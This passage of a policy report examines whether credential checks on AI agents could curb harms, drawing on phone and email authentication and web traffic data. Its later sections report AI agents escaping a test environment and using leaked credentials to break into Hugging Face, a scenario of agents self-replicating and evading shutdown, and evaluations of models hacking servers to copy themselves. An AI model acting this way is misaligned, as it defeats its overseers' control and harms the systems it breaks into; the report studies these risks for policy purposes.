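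1. The airline's phone company considers what it knows about the airline and the airline's right to use the number.
2. It records the number and a grade from A to C, signs this record with its private key and attaches it to the call.
3. The record travels with the call through any companies in between.
4. The traveller's phone company checks the signature with the matching public key. It can use the result when deciding whether to block the call or label it as likely spam.

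| Grade | Does the signing company know its customer? | Has it confirmed the customer's right to the number? |
|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Yes |
| B | Yes | No |
| C | Usually not, for example when the call comes from abroad | No |

The mathematics resembles that of Web Bot Auth, but the phone company signs each call, so the caller doesn't have to do anything. The grade doesn't reflect the purpose of the call, so a scammer who rents a real number under their own name can properly get an A.

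### Slow adoption under a legal duty

Congress required STIR/SHAKEN in a 2019 law, the TRACED Act. Large phone companies had to start signing calls by June 2021, and the last major deadline for others was 30 June 2023, according to TNS (2023), a company that analyses call traffic.

Three years after that deadline, only 54.8% of calls arrived with a signature, according to TransNexus' *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from August 2026* (2026). That figure, TransNexus' highest so far, is based on calls that hundreds of phone companies using its software received from others. The share had been as low as 38.0% a year earlier, according to TransNexus' *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from September 2025* (2025).

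Old equipment explains much of the gap. The signature can travel only over internet-based connections, so a call loses it if any part of the route uses an older kind of line. In the first half of 2025, TNS (2025) found signatures on 84% of traffic between seven of the largest companies, but on only 21% of calls involving smaller ones. Some of the loss may be deliberate, as TransNexus suspects that certain companies route calls over older lines to hide that they signed them (*STIR/SHAKEN statistics from November 2025*, 2025).

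### Robocalls with good signatures

Many illegal calls come with an A, the best grade. The FCC quotes an industry filing that found an A on 48% of them. The American Bankers Association examined 12,900 calls that spoofed the numbers of 47 large banks, retailers and healthcare providers, and more than half had an A or a B. An A on a spoofed call is wrong because the caller has no right to the number.

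Across all calls, the grades still help a receiver judge how likely a call is to be a robocall (an automated call that plays a recorded or artificial voice). In TransNexus' August data, 1.6% of calls with an A were robocalls, compared with 7.8% of calls with a C.

The 48% is also a rough real-world value for *c*, the share of harmful attempts that arrive with a valid credential, if only an A counts as valid. The share would probably be higher on a stricter network. Phone companies still connect many unsigned calls, so offenders often don't need a signature. If phone companies blocked those calls, more offenders would look for a company willing to sign.

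Such companies exist because each one grades its own customers and earns money from their calls. One firm told the FCC that providers are paid for "traffic volume, not traffic integrity". Another firm attributed 80% of the illegal calls it examined to 25 companies, out of more than 10,000 in the FCC's database. An industry body, the STI-GA, can withdraw a company's right to sign. It told the FCC that it had permanently done so on its own initiative only over unpaid fees or missing revenue data, never over improper grades. It has also acted after FCC enforcement, and STI-GA (2026) reports that government orders led to the removal and addition of many companies in 2025.

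In January 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, calls using an AI imitation of President Biden's voice urged Democratic voters not to vote. Lingo Telecom had given 3,978 of these calls an A-level attestation, and the FCC found that it had accepted its customer's assurance about the phone numbers without checking it.

### How investigators trace a call

Investigators traced the Biden calls to the political consultant Steve Kramer, but only after voters had heard the message. The FCC's *Robocalls and Transmission of Misleading or Inaccurate Caller Identification Information* (2025) records that the agency fined him $6 million in September 2024 and passed the unpaid fine to the Justice Department that December.

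Most traces go through the Industry Traceback Group, which the phone industry runs. The group asks the company that delivered a suspicious call which company passed it the call, then asks that company the same question, and so on back to the origin. Joshua Bercu, who heads the group, told Congress that a trace once took months and now takes hours or days (*Prepared Testimony of Joshua M. Bercu*, 2025). He has an interest in presenting the group well, but he gave a concrete example. After an anonymous threat to a high school in West Virginia, the group identified the number and the phone company within hours, which helped the police establish that the caller wasn't local.

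A signature can shorten a trace because it identifies the company that signed the call. The Industry Traceback Group (2025) identified a signer in 70% of its traces in 2024. But tracing depends mainly on phone companies keeping call records and having a legal duty to answer trace requests, which they must do within 24 hours. *FCC blocks eight providers for robocall traceback violations* (Telecompaper, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the FCC cut off eight companies that had ignored several requests.

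A trace often ends with a business customer who can start again elsewhere. In 2024 the phone company at the origin warned or cut off the caller in 69% of completed traces, down from 84% the year before. Bercu describes networks of shell companies that abandon one name after detection and return under another. TransNexus' *ITG traceback observations in 2025* reports that traces identified 30 or more new phone companies a month, and that some offenders had stolen a real phone company's identity. Fewer than 10% of traces ended abroad in 2025, compared with about half in 2020. The drop may not be progress, because the figure relies on where the companies say they are based.

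### Fewer complaints, larger losses

The best official measure of harm over time is the count of complaints in *The National Do Not Call Registry Data Book* (2025) from the FTC, the US consumer protection agency. The FTC's fiscal years end in September.

| Fiscal year | All complaints about unwanted calls | Complaints about robocalls |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 5.0 million | 3.4 million |
| 2022 | 3.1 million | 1.8 million |
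| 2023 | 2.1 million | 1.2 million |
| 2024 | 2.1 million | 1.1 million |
| 2025 | 2.6 million | 1.6 million |

Robocall complaints fell by two thirds in three years, then rose by 46% in 2025. The fall can't be attributed to signing alone. Every major phone company now offers call blocking to at least some customers, according to the FTC, and people may also have grown tired of complaining.

The FCC's complaint figures are a slightly better test of signing because they separate false caller ID, which signing is meant to prevent, from other problems. Between 2021 and 2024, complaints about false caller ID fell by 49%, while complaints in the category that covers automated calls fell by 28% and complaints about sales calls to people who had opted out fell by 25%. Signing probably contributed to the difference, though one complaint can count in several categories.

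The total number of robocalls has hardly changed. YouMail's *U.S. Consumers Received Just Over 4.25 Billion Robocalls in June* (2026) reports a total close to the company's monthly average for 2021. That total includes lawful calls such as appointment reminders, however, and Bercu cites YouMail data showing that scam robocalls in 2025 were running at about half their March 2021 peak.

According to Bercu, reported fraud losses grew by 25% to 30% in 2024, though the figure includes scams that never involved a phone call. He says criminals have moved from millions of recorded calls to live calls aimed at chosen victims, often using stolen personal data. His group traced 1,408 such calls in 2024, up from 607 in 2023.

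Other offenders still call in bulk but no longer need to spoof. Some rotate through thousands of real numbers and use each only once or twice. Others use SIM boxes, devices that make one operation look like thousands of separate mobile phones. A phone company may sign these calls correctly, because the numbers are genuine. Authentication can still make fraud more expensive and riskier, because SIM boxes cost more than internet calling and usually need someone in the United States to look after them, and police can arrest that person.

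### How email authentication works

Email senders, like telephone callers, can pose as someone else, because they can type any address into the "From" line. Three standards address this using public records attached to a domain name. With SPF, the domain's owner lists the servers allowed to send its mail. With DKIM, the sending server signs each message, and the owner publishes the key for checking the signature. DMARC connects these checks to the address the reader sees. It lets the owner tell receivers what to do with mail that fails, and get reports on mail sent in the domain's name. All three are free for anyone who already has a domain.

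### The 2024 rules for bulk senders

The standards were more than a decade old when Google and Yahoo made them a condition of delivery. Google's October 2023 announcement, *New Gmail protections for a safer, less spammy inbox*, said that many bulk senders didn't secure their systems properly, which let attackers hide among them. Since February 2024, anyone sending 5,000 or more messages a day to Gmail accounts has had to use all three standards and make it easy to unsubscribe. Smaller senders need only SPF or DKIM.

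Google phased in the penalties. According to Proofpoint, an email security company, Google first rejected noncompliant mail in April 2024 and began full enforcement in November 2025. Microsoft introduced similar rules in May 2025. Proofpoint says a sudden start would have blocked a lot of legitimate mail because so many senders were unprepared.

Email senders adopted authentication quickly. SiliconANGLE (2023) reported that unauthenticated mail to Gmail had already fallen by 75% after an earlier, looser requirement. Google later announced a further fall of 65% in 2024, or 265 billion fewer messages. That drop includes both mail that honest senders began to authenticate and mail that junk senders stopped sending, and Google did not give separate figures.

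Email changed faster than the telephone network for three reasons. Google, Yahoo and Microsoft run so many of the world's inboxes that no business with a mailing list could ignore their requirements. The tools were free, as they were for web certificates. And a sender could comply by changing some settings, whereas a small phone company might have to replace its equipment. Phone companies were legally required to authenticate calls, but many had exemptions.

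### What authenticated email did for tracing and fraud

Email authentication can lead an investigator to the domain that sent a message, but it doesn't identify the person behind it. Receivers can track each domain's behaviour and reject mail from the bad ones, and DMARC reports help companies discover who is impersonating them. But a blocked sender can buy a new domain for a few dollars, and email has no equivalent of the phone industry's duty to answer traceback requests within 24 hours.

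There is little sign of an effect on fraud. The 265 billion messages come to about 0.7 billion a day, so even if all of them had been junk, they would equal only about 5% of the nearly 15 billion unwanted emails Gmail blocks daily. Cloudflare reported in 2023, before the rules, that 89% of the unwanted messages it examined had passed at least one of the three checks. In the FTC's figures, email was still the most common way for scammers to reach people in 2024. The FBI counted losses of 2.9 billion dollars in 2023 and 2.8 billion in 2024 from business email compromise, in which criminals pose as a colleague or supplier to divert a payment.

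Email authentication standards can stop mail that forges an airline's exact address, but only if the airline has told receivers to reject such mail. The rules for bulk senders don't require this, and a sender can satisfy them with a DMARC setting that asks receivers to take no action. A fraudster can also pose as the airline by registering a similar-looking domain and authenticating mail from it, or by sending from a hacked account.

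### The effect on small senders

The 5,000-message threshold exempts most individuals from the stricter rules. Google counts all mail sent from the same main domain together, so a business can't stay below the limit by splitting its mail between subdomains.

Some small senders still had to change how they worked. A club that sent its newsletter through a mailing service under a gmail.com address needed its own domain. Forwarded mail is also a problem because it arrives from a server the original sender never listed. Google's *Email sender guidelines* recommend that forwarders attach a record of earlier checks, but Gmail still does its own check and may not accept the record.

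People who run a mail server at home are the most similar to owners of self-run agents. They can create a signing key for free. But Google also requires the server's IP address to match a public record that the home internet provider usually controls, and many providers won't change that record for a private customer. The usual solution is to pay a company to send the mail. Google's published results don't show how much legitimate mail the rules stopped, so the total burden on small senders is unknown.

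### How far agents on the web are comparable

Some of this would probably apply to agents. A network company such as Cloudflare handles traffic for enough websites to play the role that Google played for email. If it slowed down unsigned agents, makers of agent software would have a strong reason to add signing, and adoption could rise within months, though someone would still have to check who was signing.

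Phone companies can do that checking for telephone calls, because every call enters the network through a phone company that has a customer account and a record of the call. In May 2026, the FCC proposed making phone companies collect ownership details, identity documents and other evidence from the companies whose calls they accept. It considers this more practical than equally strict checks on callers, because its database lists 10,872 phone companies, while Americans have 471 million phone connections. Email also normally passes through a provider. A company that hosts agents could take on the same role by signing for its customers and responding to complaints. People who run their own agents have no such company. Their internet provider carries the agent's traffic, but that traffic is encrypted and mixed with the household's own browsing. Someone would have to check each owner separately,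 which the FCC prefers not to do with callers.

Google's volume threshold is also hard to apply to agents. Spam is profitable only in large quantities, so a rule for bulk senders covers most of it, but an agent may need only one fraudulent transfer to make a profit.

The biggest difference from the web is that phone and email systems ask for authentication whether a person or a program is sending, and the provider's equipment normally supplies it without the user noticing. Gmail can therefore reject an unauthenticated message without working out whether a machine wrote it. On the web, people's browsers don't sign their requests, so if the airline refused unsigned requests to block a self-run agent in its owner's browser, it would block its human customers too. Browser makers could build signing into every browser, but an agent using its owner's browser would then send its owner's signature.

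## How much agent activity meets a credential check today

The argument's fourth premise requires refusals so widespread that an agent cannot find another service that will accept it. No public measurement shows how much agent activity meets a service that demands credentials. Companies publish related figures, such as how much web traffic comes from software, which pages agents visit and how many agents sign their requests. Most of these companies sell tools for detecting or charging bots, so they have an interest in making automated traffic look large or hard to manage.

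### From automated traffic to agents

Cloudflare says software made 57.5% of requests for web pages in June 2026. The share was still above half at the end of September, according to Cloudflare's *The Internet has a second audience* (2026). Osmonbekov (2026), in *Turns out Dead Internet Theory was right*, compares the June figure with 53% from Thales, a French technology group, and notes that no company has access to activity across the whole web.

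DataDome counted only about 27% on its customers' sites in the year to June. Rijo explains that roughly 60% of those customers have a basic bot filter in front of DataDome's own, so some of the bots that Cloudflare counts never reach DataDome.

Most of this software, such as search engines, price trackers and programs that try stolen passwords, has nothing to do with agents. Wang and colleagues cite Cloudflare data in which AI bots made 8.7% of requests for web pages in 2025. DataDome puts AI traffic at 1.25% of all requests. PPC Land reports that crawlers collecting training data make 50.6% of all requests. This is probably a misreading, because *Content Independence Day, one year on* (Weiss, Albertson and Lanfear) gives training a 52% share of requests only from crawlers whose purpose Cloudflare can identify, a much smaller group than all visitors.

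Agents that act for users are a small part even of AI traffic. According to HUMAN Security's *The 2026 State of AI Traffic & Cyberthreat Benchmark Report* (2026), they made up 1.7% of it in December 2025. Training crawlers made up 74%, and scrapers, which fetch current information for AI products, made up 24%. If the agents' share was the same on DataDome's customers' sites, they made about 0.02% of all requests there. This is only an order-of-magnitude estimate, because the two companies have different customers and measured different periods.

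Agent traffic has grown since then, though unevenly. *AI agent traffic is now a two-company town* (Rijo, 2026) reports that traffic on the sites HUMAN protects fell by 4.3% in May 2026 but was about eight times as high in October as in August. The main cause of the increase was Meta's Muse, launched in September. *Half the AI bot traffic hammering your website comes from Meta* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that DataDome found a much smaller rise of 41.5% for the third quarter. Even if agent traffic had grown twentyfold since December, the rough calculation above would put it below half a percent of all requests.

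### Where agents go

HUMAN also records which kinds of page agents request. Its figures for May come from PPC Land and those for October from Rijo.

| Kind of page | 2025 | May 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Products and search | 77.0% | 76.4% | 85% |
| User accounts | 8.8% | 6.4% | Not available |
| Login | 5.0% | 5.6% | Not available |
| Checkout | 2.3% | 2.4% | 1.9% |

The checkout share fell in October because browsing grew faster than buying. Requests at checkouts still roughly doubled from the month before.

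These are percentages of requests, so they understate the importance of checks at checkout. If an agent opens 40 product pages and then makes two requests to pay, the checkout accounts for about 5% of its requests, but a credential check there would apply to the purchase. Checks on payments could therefore cover nearly every purchase on the web while applying to about 2% of agent traffic, though they would not affect agents that only read.

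The firms with the strongest reasons to refuse agents receive a small share of agent traffic. Financial services accounted for 0.23% of it in 2025 and still less than 1% in May, although their agent traffic more than doubled that month. But most firms with something to protect have now seen some agents. By the end of September, 65.2% of the customers of Arkose Labs, a fraud-prevention company, had seen them at logins, registrations or checkouts (Lagonsin 2026, *AI agents surge on protected transactions, Arkose says*). DataDome's customers' sites received more than eight times as many AI requests to login pages in June as in January.

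Few of these visits appear to be attacks. Arkose classified 77.4% of agent sessions as legitimate, compared with 7.9% of sessions from known bots, and linked no session from Muse to an attack. A site that refused every agent without a credential would therefore turn away mostly harmless ones. For bots of every kind, HUMAN found that the rates of benign and malicious automation differed by only half a percentage point across all the interactions it analysed. So if a site knows only that a visitor is a program, the odds that it is harmful are about even.

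### How many agents sign their requests

Arkose Labs found that 97.7% of legitimate agent sessions between July and September 2026 carried no verified identity. The company sells a product that judges agents by their behaviour rather than their declared identity, so it has an interest in showing that few agents have a verified identity.

HUMAN's data suggest a higher share. ChatGPT Agent, which signs its requests, sent 28.5% of agent requests on HUMAN's customers' sites in September and 15.9% in October. Arkose counts sessions while HUMAN counts requests, and the two companies have different customers. A signed request also counts as verified only if somebody checks the signature. A reasonable range for autumn 2026 is 2% to 16% of agent activity, with the lower end more relevant to logins and payments.

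More companies have begun to sign their automated requests. Lumar's *Web Bot Auth directory* lists Amazon, whose service for running agents in the cloud signs requests by default. According to the security company CHEQ, Shopify announced in May 2026 that it signs requests from its bots and agents, and Google began signing requests from some of its crawlers in June. All three are large companies that sign requests from software they run themselves.

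The share of agent requests that carry a signature could rise suddenly. Muse sent 59% of agent requests in October, and it appears to websites as an ordinary Chrome browser. If Meta made Muse sign its requests, about three quarters of the agent requests HUMAN observes would carry a signature, even if no self-run agent had started signing. A high rate of adoption would then be very little evidence that the agents that enforcement through counterparties is meant to control were signing.

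### How many sites demand a signature

A site can accept signatures without requiring them. Signed agents may then get better treatment, while unsigned agents are treated as before. A site enforces a credential requirement only if it refuses or restricts unsigned agents.

The available tools and advice are mostly about accepting signatures. The network companies Cloudflare, Vercel and Akamai can verify them. Akamai lets each customer decide whether to allow, challenge, delay or block a bot with a valid signature. specification.website, a guide for people who run websites and bots, tells sites to keep treating unsigned requests as they do now. In August 2026 Lumar described Web Bot Auth as still niche on the open web.

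Cloudflare comes closest to measuring the use of Web Bot Auth. Jesus and Morrison's *Introducing the Agent Readiness score. Is your site agent-ready?* describes a scan of the 200,000 most visited domains that checks for it by looking for published signing keys. A site needs these keys only if it sends out its own bots, so a bank that refused every unsigned agent would fail the check unless it also ran signed bots. Jesus and Morrison give no percentage for this check. The public charts on Cloudflare Radar's *AI Insights* don't track sites that require signatures, and there appears to be no other public count of them.

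Three indirect measures suggest that the number is small:

- HUMAN's customers blocked nearly 9% of agent traffic in May 2026, up from 8.2% in April. They could have done so for any reason, so the share blocked for lack of a credential must be lower.
- Only 2.4% of the 21,491 popular sites that DataDome tested stopped all ten of its test bots. The test covered only homepages, and a site that lets any program read its homepage may be stricter at login.
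- Zyte's *State of Web Access 2026* (2026) found that bot scoring, which rates how likely a visitor is to be a program, affected fewer than a third of 11,100 landing pages. Zyte sells web scraping, so its customers want to know about such barriers.

Separate entrances for agents, which would make it easier to ask for credentials, are even rarer. PPC Land cites a May 2026 study that scanned more than three million websites and found 26 that used the Universal Commerce Protocol, one of the new standards that let agents find and buy products.

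### The networks that could change the default

These figures could change quickly if the companies that deliver web pages chose new default settings, because most site owners never change them. Cloudflare has the most influence. Weiss and colleagues say that more than 20% of the web and 36% of the most visited websites use its network. They work for Cloudflare and took these percentages partly from a presentation to investors.

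Cloudflare already uses defaults in this way. Since July 2025 it has blocked AI training crawlers on new domains unless the owner chooses otherwise. PPC Land reported that from 15 September 2026 new domains would also block crawlers in Cloudflare's "Agent" category, but only on pages that carry adverts. That default would protect publishers' income but would not cover most checkouts and login pages. Blocking also requires Cloudflare to recognise the agent, and Cloudflare's free controls fully blocked only one of the seven agents that Wang and colleagues tested.

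If Cloudflare made every site on its network demand a credential, that would cover roughly a fifth to a third of all websites. The share of agent activity covered might be higher, because large sites receive more visits and other networks might follow. But site owners could switch the setting off, and many shops would have good commercial reasons to.

### How many agents are self-run

Website traffic gives only a partial view of self-run agents. Meta and OpenAI sent 89% of the agent requests that HUMAN recognised in October, and Perplexity's Comet sent another 3.6%. Everyone else, including Anthropic's browser extension, sent about 7%, so self-run agents sent less than that.

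Meta says more than 10 million people have set up Muse and about a quarter of them use it on a given day, which makes about 2.5 million daily users. If other agents send as many requests per user as Muse does, 7% of the traffic corresponds, by a crude estimate, to roughly 300,000 people a day. That figure includes users of Anthropic's extension, so the number of people with self-run agents that HUMAN recognises would be lower.

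But HUMAN may count an agent as a person if its owner runs it in their everyday browser. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* found that six of the 30 agents it covered used browser names like Chrome's and connected from home or local internet addresses. Someone who controls an agent's software can set it up the same way. An agent that writes code or sorts files on its owner's computer may not visit a website at all.

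Other sources count something different:

| Source | What it counts | Why it doesn't count self-run agents |
|---|---|---|
| Routing services | Text processed by each model | The requests go through a company, and many have nothing to do with agents |
| Model downloads | Copies fetched from a website | One person can download many times, and one copy can run many agents |
| OpenClaw's popularity | Bookmarks or installations | Many owners connect it to a closed model |
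| Internet scans | Installations that strangers can reach | A properly secured installation is invisible |

The best-known routing figure comes from a study of OpenRouter's traffic that OpenRouter and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz published in December 2025. It found that open-weight models processed about a third of the text. That shows strong demand for open weights among OpenRouter's customers, who are mostly developers. But models run on private machines don't send traffic through OpenRouter, so the figure leaves out the agents that no outsider can monitor.

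Download counts are even less useful for measuring agent activity. Meta said in April 2025 that its Llama models had reached 1.2 billion downloads. Automated systems often fetch the same file again each time they start, so far fewer people than that have downloaded the models.

OpenClaw had more than 100,000 stars on the code-sharing site GitHub by the end of January 2026, but a star only shows that someone bookmarked the project. At about the same time, the company Censys scanned the internet and found more than 21,000 OpenClaw installations that strangers could reach. The company HUMAN later studied traffic from such exposed installations and found some generating fake visits and others probing websites for hidden pages, but it did not say how many. OpenClaw's daily check for new versions could give its foundation a better count of installations, though it would miss those whose owners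 switch the check off.

Self-run agents appear to be a small minority of the agents that websites recognise. Their total number is unknown because nobody can say how many go unrecognised.

### The estimate with measured ranges

The formula for the share of harmful attempts that credential checks stop was *n* × *g* × (1 − *c*) × *d*. Evidence now supports rough limits for some of these terms, but none of it comes from offenders who use self-run agents.

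| Term | Range | Basis | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| *n*, attempts that need a service of the gated kind | 1 for fraud on websites | True by definition | The value for most other harms |
| *g*, those that end up at a service demanding credentials | 0 to 0.09 | HUMAN's figure for blocked agent traffic, as a ceiling | The actual value, which nobody has measured |
| *c*, those that come with a valid credential | 0.02 to 0.48 | Arkose's signed sessions, and the illegal phone calls with the best grade | The value once services demand credentials |
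| *d*, the rest that services recognise and refuse | 0.03 to 1 | The weakest commercial tool in a test on disguised agents, and FP-Agent's detection of all seven agents | The value for offenders on real sites |

For fraud on websites, the most favourable values give 1 × 0.09 × 0.98 × 1, or about 9%. The least favourable give zero, because perhaps hardly any site enforces credentials. Even 9% is a high estimate, because HUMAN's customers pay for protection and probably block more agents than other sites do, and offenders can avoid the sites that block them.

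We can find out which term matters most by starting from middling values and changing one at a time. Suppose that *g* is 0.05, *c* is 0.25 and *d* is 0.3, which are assumptions chosen from within the ranges, not measurements. The checks then stop 0.05 × 0.75 × 0.3, or about 1.1%, of attempts.

| Term changed | From | To | Share of attempts stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| *g* | 0 | 0.36 | 0% to 8.1% |
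| *c* | 0.48 | 0.02 | 0.8% to 1.5% |
| *d* | 0.03 | 1 | 0.1% to 3.8% |

The upper value of *g* here is Cloudflare's share of the most visited sites, to represent what a change in its defaults might achieve if offenders didn't switch providers. On these numbers, *g* affects the result most. Even perfect detection would stop less than 4% of attempts, because so few services act on it. For harms other than website fraud, *n* may be lower, which would reduce every figure in proportion. If only half the attempts needed a website, the checks would stop half as many.

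Detection would become the most important term once most services demanded credentials, unless they asked every visitor for one and no longer had to recognise agents. If *g* were 0.9, the checks would stop 2% of attempts under the weakest detection and 68% under perfect detection. But as *g* rose, *c* would probably rise too, because more offenders would obtain credentials.

An average across the web also hides large differences between harms. For theft from accounts at a bank that refuses outside agents, as JPMorgan does, *n* and *g* are both close to 1. If the bank accepts no credential from a self-run agent, *c* is zero, and the share stopped depends almost entirely on *d*. For a harm that an agent could carry out through any of a thousand similar shops, *g* is close to zero.

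To measure *g* directly for ordinary traffic, researchers could send the same requests to thousands of login and payment pages, once with a signature the site's network accepts and once without, and count how often the unsigned request fails. DataDome's test of homepages shows that such a survey is feasible on a large scale.

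## Actors and harms outside the gatekeepers' reach

The argument's fifth premise is that an agent needs services that could refuse it in order to cause the harms at issue. We can test this by asking whether each step an offender takes requires someone else's agreement. An airline can refuse to sell someone a ticket, but an agent can break into a company's server without the company's agreement, so the company can't stop the agent by refusing to deal with it.

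### Harms that need no service

An offender with an image or video model on a home computer can produce sexual images of children without contacting anyone. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds such material and gets it taken down, confirmed 1,286 AI-made abuse videos in the first half of 2025, compared with two in the same months of 2024. Its analysts believed that offenders had made them by further training freely available models. A credential check could have applied only when the offenders downloaded the model or shared the videos, and a platform that recognises such a video will remove it regardless of who posted it.

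In August 2025 the security company ESET found ransomware (software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays) that used an open-weight model from OpenAI to write its code as it ran. It turned out to be a research prototype from New York University, but it showed that attackers can also generate malicious code without an AI company's service.

Planning an attack may also require only a model and a computer. Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* notes that leading AI developers and the British and American governments' AI institutes now treat AI-enabled cyber, biological or chemical terrorism as a credible concern. If a plan requires materials, the seller can refuse the order, but because a person can place that order without an agent, the seller has to check the buyer rather than the software.

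### When the other side is a victim

The best-documented recent case of an attack agent comes from a honeypot, a decoy that looked like an unprotected AI server, which the security company Symantec ran in the summer of 2026. *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims' expense* (Markovic, 2026) reports that the operators of an attack tool mistook the decoy for a real model and sent it their full instructions. They wanted the model to find targets, break in, steal data and install cryptocurrency-mining software, working for up to 100,000 steps without asking a person. Symantec captured the instructions but did not observe a break-in, so the tool's success rate is unknown.

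| Step | Who is on the other side | Could a credential check apply? |
|---|---|---|
| Use a model | A stranger who left a server open | Yes, if the owner restricted access |
| Search for targets | Anyone with a machine on the internet | No |
| Break in and take data | The victim | No, the agent exploits a fault and doesn't ask for access |
| Install mining software | The victim | No |
| Exchange the cryptocurrency for money | Usually an exchange | Yes, on the person who sells it |

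The operators use a stranger's model to avoid paying for computing power, and they have no account of their own for an AI company to close. Some of the servers they look for run open-weight models, while others forward requests to a closed model through a company's paid account. Zenity Labs' *Bring your own agent* describes three more operators who used decoy servers in this way between March and May 2026. Two were running automated security-testing tools, and the third was running a coding agent with instructions meant to suppress the model's refusals.

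F5's *AI capabilities are advancing faster than AI security* cites a January 2026 count of 175,000 exposed servers in 130 countries, all running Ollama, a popular program for using open-weight models. Their owners could keep strangers out with an ordinary password. They don't need to know whether a visitor is an agent or who is responsible for it, because no stranger should be using the server.

Scam messages are different because they pass through a phone company or email provider that, unlike the recipient, is not a victim and can refuse to carry them, as the telephone and email rules show. Once a message arrives, though, the victim may make the payment personally, so the victim's bank sees a real customer with a valid login and has no agent to detect. The receiving bank has a better chance of stopping the fraud because it knows who opened the account.

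### Harms that need a willing service

Fraudsters who want money usually need other people to cooperate. They may have to open accounts, buy advertising or phone numbers, and turn the proceeds into money they can spend. In January 2026 researchers exposed an operation called silver.inc, which sold access to other people's AI servers. Techzine's *First large scale LLMjacking generates tens of thousands of attacks* describes it as a marketplace. The sellers faced no credential check when they took over the servers. But the marketplace also needed a web address, a place to advertise and a way to take payment, reportedly including PayPal, and the companies providing these services could each have asked who was behind it.

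People ran that business, and there appears to be no well-documented case of a self-run agent that bought or opened everything it needed for a fraud. Such cases may be rare, or services may have failed to recognise them.

These examples show that *n*, the share of attempts that need a gated type of service, depends heavily on which services are included. It is near zero for producing abusive images. For fraud, it is close to 1 if the services include the banks and exchanges where offenders collect their money. But those businesses already have to identify their customers, so a separate credential for the agent would add little.

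### What checks do to different actors

| Actor | Main effect of credential checks |
|---|---|
| Careless lawful users | Stop or trace |
| Petty fraudsters | Stop some and trace others |
| Organised crime with its own suppliers | Delay |
| People using their own valid credentials | Trace |
| People using someone else's credentials | Miss, and may trace the wrong person |
| States | Mostly miss |
| Agents with no person in charge | Stop or delay at services, but miss break-ins |

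Careless users are the easiest to deal with because they aren't hiding. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) recommends that firms ask five questions about an agent they deal with: who is behind it, what it can do, what it may spend, what links its actions to someone's instructions, and who can stop it. Knowing who could stop the agent would have helped the Australian gym whose booking system an agent misused, because staff could have called the owner. These questions don't help with exposed model servers, because a server that only waits for connections never has to present a credential.

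A petty fraudster may have only one bank card and one phone, both in their own name. If a service demands proof of identity, some fraudsters will give up and others will leave a trail. Many now depend on services because they lack the skill to break into computers, but that could change. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI expects criminals to get freely available models that are as good at hacking as OpenAI's best internal model was in July 2026. He imagines them telling such a model to make money "by any means necessary" (Defense One, 2026). A fraudster who can steal data directly has less need of a shop or a phone company, so *n* would fall.

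Organised groups can divide the work. One group takes over servers, another sells access and a third uses it, and none of them checks the others' identities. Some also use hosts that ignore complaints. If a legitimate supplier turns them away, they lose time finding another. They are more vulnerable when they collect money from the public, as the spam sellers were when card networks acted against their bank accounts.

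Offenders who use their own valid credentials pass the check, but the police can trace them afterwards if the service has kept records and they live where the police can act. The police can't trace offenders this way if the credentials are stolen. WatchGuard's podcast episode *Skynet Comes Online* discusses a criminal service that was selling 153 million stolen driver's licences. A copy of a licence shouldn't satisfy a check that also compares the holder's face with the photograph, but it may satisfy a weaker one.

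Digital credentials can also leak, and AI agents as well as people can find them. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from a closed test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a website that hosts AI models. According to OpenAI, one agent found 14 Hugging Face users' credentials in a public dataset and shared them with other agents. The agents then used exposed credentials together with flaws in Hugging Face's systems to gain further access. Leaked credentials like these keep working until their owner or the service cancels them.

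States can avoid most checks because they can issue genuine identity documents, set up companies and run their own computers. In July 2025 Ukraine's computer emergency team reported malware that used an open-weight Chinese model to generate commands to run on infected machines. The team linked it, with moderate confidence, to APT28, a hacking group that Western governments attribute to Russian military intelligence. The model ran on Hugging Face's service, so a customer check could have applied. But a check would probably only have delayed the hackers, since a state can easily run the same model itself. A service could refuse identity documents from a hostile state, but that would also exclude the country's ordinary citizens.

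### Agents with no person in charge

An agent might also keep running after its owner has abandoned it or lost control of it. In 2024 the evaluation group METR analysed a hypothetical scenario it called rogue replication, in which AI agents more capable than those of the time acquire resources, copy themselves and evade shutdown. METR considered crimes such as email fraud as a source of income for the agents, and found no decisive barrier to their multiplying on a large scale.

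Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Sovereign Agent*, set out what an agent would need to keep going without a human sponsor. It would have to cover its own costs:

**expected income ≥ model use + tools + servers + transaction fees + failed attempts**

Qu and colleagues say that no fully independent agent exists yet, partly because this condition is hard to meet. They cite the Remote Labor Index, a 2025 test built from real freelance projects, in which the agent Manus completed only 2.5% of the projects to a professional standard. Newer agents would probably do better. *OpenLife* (2026) describes agents that run for months with no assigned task. One compiled its essays into a book and put it on sale, and on day 85 a stranger bought a copy for 5 dollars, the first money any of the project's agents had earned on its own. Renting one server chip for 85 days at a dollar an hour would cost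 2,040 dollars, though the agent wasn't trying to maximise its income.

An agent with an income can still be stopped if it runs on one rented server, because the host can shut it down. Qu and colleagues therefore add a second condition, that new copies start faster than other people can shut the old ones down. Identity checks at hosts could slow copying, and a good complaints system could speed up removal.

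An agent with no person in charge would also have trouble opening accounts. It has no passport or legal identity, so it can't honestly obtain a credential that leads to a responsible person. It would have to use a credential left over from its former owner, take someone else's, find a person to act for it or use services that don't check identity. A stablecoin wallet would let it hold money without an account, but many suppliers require identification as well as payment. In principle, identity checks are therefore better suited to stopping this kind of agent than to stopping a human offender with a real passport.

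### What newer evaluations found

An agent can avoid those checks if it takes over computers instead of renting them. Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, tested whether current models can do this. They told an agent to break into a particular server and install a working copy of an AI model and its agent software there. The server had one simple, deliberate weakness and no defences. An attempt counted as a success if the copy answered requests.

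Excluding runs in which the model refused, the open-weight model Qwen3.6-27B, which is small enough for a home graphics card, succeeded in 33% of attempts. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, succeeded in 81%, up from 6% for Opus 4, released nine months earlier. The Claude models installed a copy of an open-weight model because they have no access to their own weights.

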